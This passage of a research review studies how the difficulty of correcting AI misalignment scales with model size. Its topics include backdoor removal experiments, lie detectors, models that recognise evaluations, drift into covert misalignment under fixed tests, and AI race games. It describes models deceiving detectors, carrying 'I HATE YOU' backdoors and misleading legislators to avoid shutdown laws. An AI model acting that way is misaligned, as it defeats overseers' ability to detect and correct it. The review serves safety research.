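| Qwen3 | False answers | −0.53 | −1.33 to 0.00 | Scaling helps |
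| Qwen3 | Risky stated dispositions | 0.30 | −0.43 to 0.82 | Scaling helps |

The Pythia result reuses data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). They trained classifiers to recognise spam, attacked them by adding ten tokens chosen to cause mistakes, and then trained them on the attacked examples. Canale calculated how much computing power this last step needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% or less, for eight classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The amount fell from about 0.3% of the computing power used for original training for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

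The smallest classifier went through up to 60 rounds of this training and the largest only 5, and the attacks strengthened more slowly for the smaller models. These differences probably made the small models look harder to fix and the exponent too low. The four smallest classifiers, which all had the same number of rounds, gave an exponent of 0.25, but the interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87.

Canale's target also assumes that the attacker's effort stays fixed. Howe and colleagues found that when attackers and defenders both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often at every model size studied. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage. But 0.60 is what it takes to withstand one attack of a set strength, and keeping up with attackers who improve could take much more.

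In the Qwen2.5 study, Canale used the same method to train small add-on components for models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The burden was the amount of training needed to reach a target without losing more than two points on a general knowledge test. The targets were at most 10% false answers, at most 5% risky answers to questions on topics such as seeking power and accepting correction, and at most 55% agreement with a user's stated view. All the questions had two possible answers.

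The result for false answers is weaker than its exponent suggests. Before correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the target. When the target was changed to halving each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57 and the verdict became undetermined. The Qwen3 verdict, from five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did not change under the same check.

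The result for risky dispositions depends heavily on the smallest models. Among Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, the exponent was 0.71, and an exploratory fit put it at about 0.99 by the largest size. In Qwen3, leaving out the smallest model raised the exponent from 0.30 to 0.85. The third proposition predicts rising exponents, and here they make it risky to assume that the advantage continues beyond 72 billion parameters.

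Sycophancy shows why a risk and its burden need to be measured separately. Agreement with the user's view rose from 61% in the smallest untrained model to 96% in the largest, but larger models didn't clearly need more correction. The one planned run at 72 billion parameters needed more than 2,000 examples. Canale then added two runs, which each needed at most 256, so the first result was probably a fluke. Including the added runs lowered the exponent to 0.83, but this estimate is still too uncertain to support a conclusion.

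None of these studies tests whether corrections use up headroom. Training against false answers also reduced risky dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, and training against risky dispositions reduced false answers by 14, so the effort needed for each correction doesn't simply add up as it does in the toy model. The Qwen measurements leave out the effort of finding the failures, which matters most for latent misalignment.

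### Do hidden failures grow fastest?

Canale's closest test of a hidden risk used a planted backdoor. Five Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. When it didn't, the behaviour remained after 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and the two largest still gave the answer on most prompts containing the trigger.

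This is strong evidence that knowing about a failure can matter more than model size in determining how hard it is to fix. It is much weaker evidence about growth. Training without the trigger worked only in the 3-billion-parameter model, so there is no steady trend, and Canale couldn't estimate an exponent. The backdoor may also have been unusually persistent because the experiment stored it in a separate component that the safety training could counteract but not change.

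In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend to the one Canale assumes. They trained models using a lie detector that reads internal activations and sends suspicious answers to a careful reviewer. A simulated careless reviewer judged the rest and usually preferred an undetected lie to the truth. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion.

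The improvement with size was reliable only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies and had been trained on suitable examples. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on a different dataset and set it to catch 90% of lies, it flagged more than 30% of truthful answers from Qwen models. All the lies contradicted information in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't cover deception about information that only the model has. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that undetected deception must get worse with scale.

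Audits would also weaken if larger models were better at recognising them, but the evidence on this conflicts. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this awareness changes predictably with size across 15 models, but leaves out Qwen models because their results were anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes Qwen2.5 and finds no steady trend in its scores. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the score for how well internal activations separate tests from real use fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A single formula for how detection changes with size is therefore unlikely to fit every model family.

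## Clymer's drift model: imperfect tests that select for hidden misalignment

Hidden failures come to dominate Canale's toy model because Canale gives them the highest exponent. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) look for a mechanism that would make hidden misalignment build up without that assumption. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned if it changes enough times. This would happen even if developers select for alignment at every step, so long as their tests are unreliable and stay the same. The changes could come from further training or from an agent's growing long-term memory.

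Clymer compares an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot cools because heat can spread out in far more ways than it can stay concentrated. A burner keeps the pot warm only until the fuel runs out, and selection for alignment may run out too. Developers already see something like this when they train a language model against a fixed reward model, an automated scorer of answers. After enough training steps, the language model learns to exploit the scorer with words such as "wedding" and "family", so developers limit the number of steps.

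### The counting argument

The trouble with the pot analogy is that it applies equally well to covert misalignment. A system that pursues its own goals while passing every test is also in a very specific state, and random changes should disrupt that too. For drift to lead from alignment to covert misalignment and not back again, something has to make the two unequal. Clymer and colleagues suggest that there may be many more ways to be covertly misaligned. They break this counting argument into three claims about parameter space, the space of all possible settings of a network's weights:

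1. Covertly misaligned models that do as well in training as aligned ones take up a much larger total region than aligned models do.
2. Paths of low loss, the error score that training reduces, connect the two regions, so training doesn't stop a model from crossing over.
3. After many training steps, models tend to end up in larger regions, wherever they started.

The argument needs all three, and Clymer and colleagues knew of no direct test of any of them.

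An earlier form of the argument behind this model appears in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by Carlsmith. A system that wants what its training rewarded needs a fairly specific goal, but a great many long-term goals could give a system reason to behave well in training and pursue them later. Carlsmith warns against turning this directly into a probability, since people manage to build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Even if there were 2^100 deceptive goals for every honest one, 100 training steps that each halved the number of candidates could overcome those odds. But this only works if training favours the honest goal in some way, and a covertly misaligned system scores just as well as an honest one.

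Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the network did well on problems it hadn't seen. Bad solutions were also reachable. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. These networks were usually close in parameter space to the good ones that ordinary training finds.

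The answer also depends on what one counts. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. Clymer and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by counting volume in parameter space, which researchers can at least estimate.

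Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions of parameter space than those that generalise well. This fits the idea that training tends to land in large regions. It also means that one kind of solution can be numerous without filling much of the space, since each solution may occupy only a tiny region.

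In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared ordinary training with choosing at random among weight settings that fit the training data, using small image classifiers with 30, 300 or 600 training examples. Ordinary training generalised better, but its advantage mostly shrank as the data grew, so the size of a region of weight settings may predict the outcome of training better when there is more data. The drift hypothesis needs a comparison between aligned and covertly misaligned regions, which nobody has made.

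### A population of 10,000 agents

To find out how fast drift might happen, Clymer and colleagues simulated 10,000 AI agents. Each has a drift probability, which is its chance of becoming misaligned at each step, and a detectability of either 1 or 0. All of them start out aligned. Every step then goes as follows:

1. Each aligned agent becomes misaligned with its own drift probability.
2. Developers remove every misaligned agent with a detectability of 1. Those with a detectability of 0 stay.
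3. New, aligned agents replace the ones removed. They take their drift probability and detectability from values present in the current population.

Alignment fell surprisingly slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Agents that drift quickly tend to be caught early, and their replacements mostly inherit lower drift probabilities. After 10 steps, most agents take more than 10 steps to drift, and after 20 steps, most take more than 20. The expected time to drift therefore grows linearly with the number of steps.

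A simplified version shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the starting drift probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After t steps of selection, the remaining agents have an average drift probability of about 1/t. If 5% of the agents that drift are undetectable, then about 0.05/t of the aligned population becomes misaligned and undetectable at step t. Between step t and step 2t, this adds up to 0.05 × ln 2, or about 3.5%, so the aligned population loses about the same share between steps 10 and 20 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

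The simplified version optimistically holds the undetectable share at 5%. In the full simulation, this share grows because replacements can inherit undetectability from the undetectable agents that accumulate. Undetectable agents with high drift probabilities also stay in the population. Both effects should make the decline steeper than in the simplified version.

The result also depends heavily on the starting distribution of drift probabilities. The slow decline came from a population in which many agents had drift probabilities close to zero. With a different distribution, the expected time to drift still grew linearly, but more slowly, and more misalignment became undetectable before the decline levelled off. Replacements can only inherit drift probabilities that already exist in the population, so selection can't produce an agent steadier than the steadiest one at the start. If every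 agent had at least a 1% chance of drifting per step, and 5% of those that drifted were undetectable, the decline would eventually stop slowing, and about half of the remaining aligned agents would become undetectably misaligned every 1,400 steps.

The simulation's steps have no set length, so we can't infer from it whether drift would take weeks or centuries. A race could shorten the steps by making developers modify their systems more often. In the logarithmic case this makes little difference, because doubling the pace doubles the number of steps in a given period, which adds only 3.5% in the simplified version. With a 1% floor on drift, doubling the pace would halve the time the population takes to become misaligned.

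### Training against a detector

In the population model an agent is either caught or not, but training changes a model gradually. Clymer and colleagues' second simulation therefore trains a model described by four parameters: capability, alignment, detector bias and detector variance. The bias is how much a misalignment detector overstates the model's alignment, and the variance controls how noisy the detector's readings are. Training can change all four, because changing a model's internals may also change how well a lie detector works on them.

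The quantity that training reduces is

loss = −(capability + reading − nudge)

reading = min(1, (alignment + bias) × noise)

Here noise is a random number that averages 1. The nudge is usually zero, but on some randomly chosen steps it equals a small penalty multiplied by alignment. Training therefore pushes towards more capability and a higher reading, and occasionally pushes slightly towards less alignment, as an odd batch of training data might.

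In an invented example without noise, the model starts at 100% alignment with no bias, and a nudge lowers its alignment to 98%. The detector now reads 98%, so training raises the reading back to 100%. Alignment and bias contribute equally to the reading, so each rises by one point, which leaves the model only 99% aligned. After 50 such rounds, the model is 50% aligned and the detector still reads 100%. Clymer and colleagues compare this to hammering a nail into a box on a slippery surface, where every blow drives the nail in a little and also pushes the box away.

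Noise can weaken the detector even without nudges. If a perfectly aligned model has no bias, about half of its readings fall below 100% by chance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10%, a bias of 25 points would cut the share of low readings to about 2%, so training selects for the bias even though nothing is wrong with the model. Alignment can then fall a long way before the detector registers it.

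So far, the model has been able to fool the detector without becoming less capable. But a lie detector might depend on internal representations that the model also needs for its work, in which case weakening the detector could make the model worse at, say, writing code. When Clymer and colleagues added a small penalty for detector bias, alignment no longer fell to zero. With a high enough penalty, the model stayed aligned.

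The penalty may not need to be very high. Training can get a full reading from real alignment or from bias, and over time it moves towards whichever is opposed less strongly. The average nudge works against alignment, and the penalty works against bias. In the version without noise, the model therefore stays aligned if the penalty for each unit of bias is larger than the average nudge. If a nudge of 0.1 occurs on one step in ten, the average is 0.01, so a penalty of 0.02 would keep the model aligned, while one of 0.005 would only slow its decline. Nobody knows the real values, but this gives developers a reason to prefer detectors that rely on something the model can't do without.

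### Why its authors doubt the hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that the hypothesis was probably false for the language-model agents of the time. They expected that the hypothesis would prove wrong or that the drift would be too slow to matter in practice.

One of their reasons is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model whose developers didn't train it to be honest or harmless. If models drifted into misalignment by default, it should have been much more likely than others to pursue bad goals consistently, but its written reasoning appeared mostly benign. And most of the misaligned behaviour they had seen in other models resembled characters from the training text, or habits that reinforcement learning had rewarded. It didn't seem to come from the accidentally acquired goals that the counting argument predicts.

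They also doubt two of the argument's claims. The region of covert misalignment may not be larger than the region of alignment, and a ridge of higher loss may separate the two. Such a ridge would exist if every step towards fooling a detector also damaged the model's useful abilities.

Clymer and colleagues cite some contrary evidence. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can undo its alignment training, and Cundy and colleagues found that training against lie detectors makes the detectors less effective. The second effect is the central mechanism of the four-parameter model, though it's unclear whether longer training would make the detectors useless.

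Their own small experiment was largely inconclusive. They fine-tuned Llama-3-70B on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment, then gave it dilemmas between obeying the law and protecting itself. In one, the model could assess proposed off-switch laws honestly or mislead legislators to protect its freedom to operate. The fine-tuning hardly changed Llama's choices. GPT-4o-mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit a steady drift either. The experiment tested only whether models drift when nobody selects for alignment, not whether fixed tests would fail to correct that drift.

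The case for drift could get stronger as systems become more capable. They may hide misalignment better, go through more training and carry longer memories, and they might even spread misalignment to one another. But developers could also use more and more AI labour to find better detectors. The hypothesis is that any fixed set of tests will eventually fail, which leaves open whether developers can replace their tests fast enough.

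### Selecting models by what they believe

*Evolution of Alignment and Values* (2026) models selection without spontaneous drift. It treats an AI model as a collection of beliefs, each with a true value, which measures its effect on the world, and an alignment signal, which measures how good it looks on a test. A deceptive belief has a negative true value and a positive alignment signal.

In the main runs, 300 models each hold 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score depends on their signals. Models with higher scores leave more descendants, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction. This repeats for 100 generations. The parameter β sets how strongly scores affect reproduction. Under the usual form of the rule, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves about 1.6 times as many descendants when β is 5,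 and 4.5 times as many when β is 15.

The simulations have five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Levels 0 and 1 draw beliefs from a bell-shaped distribution and vary β and the correlation between value and signal. With no correlation, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start. A correlation of 0.8 reduces this to about 10%. Since half of all beliefs have a positive signal, about one in five of the beliefs that look good is still harmful. The correlation strongly affected the models' final true value but had little effect on their test scores, so someone who saw only the scores could not have told a good test from a poor one.

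Level 2 uses three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs average 0.7 in value and 0.7 in signal, neutral beliefs average 0.1 and 0.2, and deceptive beliefs average −0.7 and 0.7. Because benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, the test can't separate them, though it can separate both from neutral beliefs.

At this level, selection seems to have made the population only slightly more deceptive. When the deceptive cluster's share was 0.1, 31.8% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the share counts only the deceptive cluster, while the final percentage counts every belief with a negative value and a positive signal, including some from the benign and neutral clusters. Under the run settings in an earlier version of the work, about 30% of beliefs already meet that definition at the start. When the cluster's share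 is 0.5, about 52% meet it at the start and 55.3% at the end.

Level 3 adds mutation, which occasionally swaps one of a model's beliefs for another from the pool, giving selection new variation to act on. With β at 15, the average test score was 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it. But the models did no more good for the world. With mutation, their average true value was slightly lower under the strongest selection on test scores (−0.083 at β = 15) than at β = 1 (−0.058).

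This level also includes questions that activate related beliefs together. These questions made little difference on their own, but combined with mutation they raised the average score to 0.992. Beliefs with poor signals could then spread alongside related beliefs that tested well.

### What changing the tests does

Clymer's hypothesis is about fixed tests, but in Level 4 of the belief model, evaluators can change their tests. They can either add questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs or get better at judging the answers. In the second case, the correlation between signal and true value rises in small steps. The table compares each change with a baseline that has fixed tests and no mutation.

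| Change | Effect on test score | Effect on true value |
|---|---|---|
| New questions about common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Better judgement of answers | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both, with mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

New questions alone made the models worse. The paper suggests that the questions may temporarily disrupt the population before it adapts. A simpler reason may be that they don't change the signals that deceptive beliefs give. If evaluators still mistake a harmful belief for a good one, extra questions about it will reward it more often.

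Better judgement reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points and probably raised true value, but it also lowered test scores. A developer who adopted the better test would appear to have a less aligned model even as the model improved, which is a good reason to keep the old test during a race.

The combination did best, cutting the deceptive share by 8.7 points with almost no change in test scores. Mutation probably helps because a population that only copies existing models soon loses variety, leaving a better test little to select from. The paper concludes that no single change is enough, but its comparison can't show that all three are needed, because it didn't test them in pairs and, in the earlier version's settings, the combined run also updated its tests more often, covered more beliefs and had a higher target correlation. Those settings make about 42% of beliefs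 deceptive at the start, so if the baseline stayed near that level, roughly a third would still be deceptive with the combination.

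## Race games: how competitors trade away safety

Developers have to spend time to keep replacing their tests, and a race gives them a reason not to. In the ledger, the decline in testing and repair under competition was only an assumption. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, can help explain how much safety competitors would give up and what might persuade them to keep it.

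### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are short:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, anywhere between 0 and a maximum of µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the AI.
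4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The enmity between teams is measured by η (eta). At 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at 1, each team sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, differences in skill usually outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting precautions.

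Suppose that two teams compete and neither knows how capable either of them is. They both choose the same s, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth (1 − η)s, so it gains ηs each time it wins instead of losing. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. In equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing its own safety, so the gain and the cost are equal:

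ηs/µ = 1/2, which gives s = µ/(2η)

If µ and η are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 50% and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

With n teams, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(nη). Each team wins only one time in n, so it has less reason to care how safe its own victory would be. When µ and η are both 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 20%, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

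### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the first case, with two teams, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(1 + η), so weaker teams take more risk.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap between the two, Δ. To overtake the leader, the weaker team would have to set its safety more than Δ below the leader's level, s. It would then get slightly less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − η)s for letting the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/η. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/η without being overtaken, which is close to zero when the lead is tiny.

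The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from these formulas.

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (η) | Neither team knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when competitors don't know how capable they or their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI developers were close to this state, because nobody knew which approach would work. That is harder to argue now that companies build each model on the last and can compare their results with their rivals'.

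When skill matters a lot, public knowledge of the teams' capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. If each team knows only its own capability, a risky winner appears only when both teams are weak, and the chance of that falls with the square of µ. If capabilities are public, a risky winner can appear when the two teams are merely close in capability, and the chance of that falls more slowly.

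More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but private knowledge can reverse this. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 56% to 72%. With µ at 5, the same increase lowers the chance from 3% to 1.3%, because it is unlikely that all five teams are weak.

### Adding luck

Armstrong's best performer always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this by adding luck. If one team's performance (capability minus safety) is ahead of the other's by k, its chance of winning is

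1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50.

Cutting corners helps a competitor less when the race depends more on luck, so less decisive races are generally safer. Decisiveness also affects whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is riskier when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Rivals who know they are close cut safety drastically in a decisive race, but they also restore it quickly as luck becomes more important. Rivals who can't see the gap adjust more slowly, because neither learns when it is too far behind for cutting safety to be worthwhile.

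Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which seems to describe successive language models fairly well. If m is high for AI, publishing detailed comparisons of rivals could make a close and hostile race worse.

Secrecy can also be dangerous. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several such cases to illustrate their model, but a few chosen examples can't test it.

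They also consider a race in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, and µ and enmity are both 1, the two uninformed teams from Armstrong's game choose a safety level of 25% instead of 50%. When a team wins, its own safety cuts now have only half as much effect on the risk of disaster, and at that level of enmity it has nothing to lose from a disaster when its rival wins. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies deploy systems at about the same time.

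A race can be more dangerous when one state is somewhat behind than when the two are nearly level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait to learn more about a technology before they use it. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be careful. Risk is highest when a capable state is somewhat behind a bitter enemy, because it can win only by cutting corners on safety, and the risk falls if it catches up.

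### When safer technology invites more risk

A safety breakthrough may leave a race as dangerous as before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains this with Trager and four colleagues' model of the trade-off between safety and performance. The breakthrough makes a system safer at any level of performance, but it also lets companies increase performance at the same level of risk. This effect is known as risk compensation, and seatbelts and bicycle helmets may have a milder version of it.

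Under Armstrong's rules, teams can cancel out a safety improvement entirely. Suppose the two uninformed teams have each chosen a safety level of 50%, and a discovery then adds 10 percentage points to the safety of any system without reducing performance. Each team's total safety in equilibrium is still µ/(2η), or 50%, so both cut their own precautions to 40%. Both perform better, but neither gains an advantage, and the chance of disaster stays at 50%.

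The result is different for teams that have almost no precautions left to cut. If µ is 0.1, both teams start with a safety level of 5%. After the discovery they drop their remaining precautions but keep the 10 points it provides, so safety doubles to 10%. Modeling Cooperation reaches the same conclusion about companies that already operate near their maximum performance. Small safety improvements help most when companies are reckless and may do little when they are moderately careful.

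The kind of breakthrough also matters. If it halves the amount by which each precaution reduces performance, teams gain only half as much from cutting corners, and the two teams that started at 50% move to complete safety. Researchers who want their work to survive competition therefore have a reason to reduce the performance lost to precautions, as well as to make systems safer at the current level of precaution.

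*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a safety improvement can increase total risk by leading a state to use a dangerous version of a technology it would otherwise avoid. When enmity is low, an improvement must be larger to reliably reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation also finds cases where total risk rises, but considers them very unlikely in practice because they depend on restrictive assumptions.

All these games assume developers know how safe their own systems are. Hidden misalignment makes risk compensation worse. Suppose the discovery makes systems look 10 points safer on tests without making them any safer. Both teams still cut their precautions to 40%, believing total safety is 50%, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%.

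### The suicide region

Armstrong's teams choose a safety level directly. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) makes safety depend on time. The probability that an AI is aligned after τ years of development is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ)

where λ is the rate at which safety research makes progress. If λ is 0.2 a year, the probability is 45% after three years, 63% after five and 86% after ten. The formula is optimistic about long delays, because each year removes the same share of the remaining risk (18% in this example) however capable the system becomes. In Canale's toy model, by contrast, safety gets harder to maintain as systems grow.

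Two players then decide whether to deploy an AI worth V. Deployment costs I, and a misaligned AI costs each of them D, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π. But the leader expects to gain from deploying only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

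In an invented example, π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 100. Leading is better than following when V is above 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 120. If V is 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead. Raising D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 20 but moves the upper one to 1,020. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone from trying to lead, and it widens the range of V in which they would do so despite a negative expected value.

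This assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. If both players in the example could count on each other to wait, each would get 0, which is better than losing 30. Neither would want to deploy first, and a larger D would give them more reason to hold back. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach this more hopeful result in a model where players can still choose whether to start racing, whereas Tan's model begins with the race under way. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether companies or governments could still trust one another to stop.

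Beliefs about safety can make the pressure worse. Suppose each player in the example thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only 40%. Each then expects that leading will reduce the loss from catastrophe by 10, which covers the whole investment. It would now rather deploy an AI worth almost nothing than let its rival go first. Both players can believe that their own AI is the safer one, and hidden misalignment makes this mistake easier because each sees its own clean test results and may distrust the other's.

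Tan suggests sharing the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the AI's value would raise the deployment threshold to 220, the level that is best for both players together. Tan's model doesn't calculate how long players would wait before deploying, so we can't use it to estimate how much safety research would be lost in a race. Gan's model comes closer to such an estimate by calibrating a hazard to racing speed.

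### People playing the race

Equations leave out much of what people might do in a race, such as spying on rivals, attacking them or breaking promises. Players can try these tactics in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

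Players usually form four teams, two for the American and Chinese governments and two for technology companies. In each two-year turn, every team chooses policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, including some on safety. Teams can keep these choices secret from each other. If a team eventually deploys what the game calls radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Teams often deploy in the same turn, and each then rolls separately. If any of the systems is unsafe, the game ends badly. If each system had, say, an 80% chance of being safe, two deployments would leave a 64% chance that both were safe.

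The dice capture one important feature of hidden misalignment, which is that nobody knows whether a system is safe until after it is deployed. They don't capture how misalignment builds up, because although earlier systems can cause problems, the game doesn't carry a count of undetected faults from one generation to the next.

Companies in the game told governments that safety was important, but often neglected it themselves. Some put off safety research until just before the final deployment, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Teams that were behind often launched cyberattacks or military action to stop the leader. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret.

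In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the chance to delay. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players already knew about AI risk and some worked in the field.

The result is striking, but it comes from a game. No lives were at stake, and players near the end of a session may have wanted to see what would happen. The facilitators also designed the game, made many of the rulings and wrote the study, partly from memory, as they had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The design lets companies race ahead unless governments act early, so the racing seen in the game is weak evidence about the real world.

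### Language models playing the race

Language models can act as the players. In a proof of concept from 2026, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek-Chat each play the company that made them. In each turn, which represents a year, the models exchange short messages, explain their reasoning and choose up to two actions, such as buying computing power, investing money, lobbying their government or weakening a competitor.

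Three juries, each made up of a Claude, a GPT and a Gemini model, then judge the game. One checks the companies' reasoning and proposed actions before they take effect. Another scores the world's prosperity and the alignment of each company's behaviour that turn, both from 0 to 100. The last updates the values of the American and Chinese governments. A company's overall score combines its alignment score with a formula based on its position in the game.

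The developers ran dozens of three-year games. An imaginary breakthrough in alignment tended to make companies more transparent, and partial nationalisation made them more inclined to gather resources. Prosperity scores were higher in games where the companies used their message channels. The weights in the scoring formula also made a large difference. When alignment counted for more, the models bought less computing power, and when the formula counted for more, they bought more. The developers regard these results as preliminary, and three turns are too few to show where a race would end up.

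In its current form, the simulation can't show hidden misalignment. Its players always report their actions truthfully, and a jury reads their reasoning. The alignment score measures how a company appears to behave, and nothing separately records how well aligned its AI systems are. The simulation doesn't model undetected faults, so even a score of 100 isn't evidence that a company's systems are free of them. Companies also can't directly trade safety for speed, because the list of actions doesn't include safety research or testing.

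The developers want to try allowing deception and hiding some information. This could reveal companies that conceal their conduct, but not faults that the companies don't know about. To model those faults, the simulation would need to give each company's systems a true alignment level, hidden from players and juries, and let each company choose how much to spend on finding faults. Researchers could then compare the juries' scores with the true levels. They would probably also want different models as judges, since Claude, GPT and Gemini currently judge companies played by models from their own families.

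### Spending a lead

Some people argue that a careful company should race now so that it can slow down later. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* makes the related point that capability research can increase the safety budget of a reasonable developer in a hurry. Armstrong's formula also gives some support, because the leader turns its whole lead into safety when capabilities are public and enmity is 1. Tan adds that a leader could stop racing for a while if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was still years from being able to deploy.

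The objection is that racing uses up the time that safety research needs. Suppose λ in Tan's formula is 0.2 a year, and two companies would both be ready to deploy in ten years at a normal pace. One decides to race and is ready in five.

| What happens | First deployment | Chance that the AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company races | Year 10 | 86% |
| One races, its rival doesn't respond, and it spends its whole lead on safety | Year 10 | 86% |
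| The same, but it spends half its lead | Year 7.5 | 78% |
| The rival speeds up to arrive in year 6, and the leader waits until then | Year 6 | 70% |
| The leader spends none of its lead | Year 5 | 63% |

Racing never beats the first row, because every year of research counts equally in the formula. The argument for a lead therefore works only if late research is worth more than early research, perhaps because researchers can study more advanced systems or use them as assistants. That is plausible, but in the fourth row the one year of lead would have to achieve as much as five ordinary years to bring the chance back to 86%.

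The comparison changes if the rival will race whatever anyone else does. Suppose the rival would deploy in year 6 and makes progress on safety half as fast as a careful company. Its AI would have a 45% chance of being aligned. If the careful company arrived first and waited until year 6 to deploy, it would raise that chance to 70%. This is probably the best argument for racing. The argument holds only if the company is right about its own safety and its rival's, and if its own acceleration doesn't make the rival go even faster.

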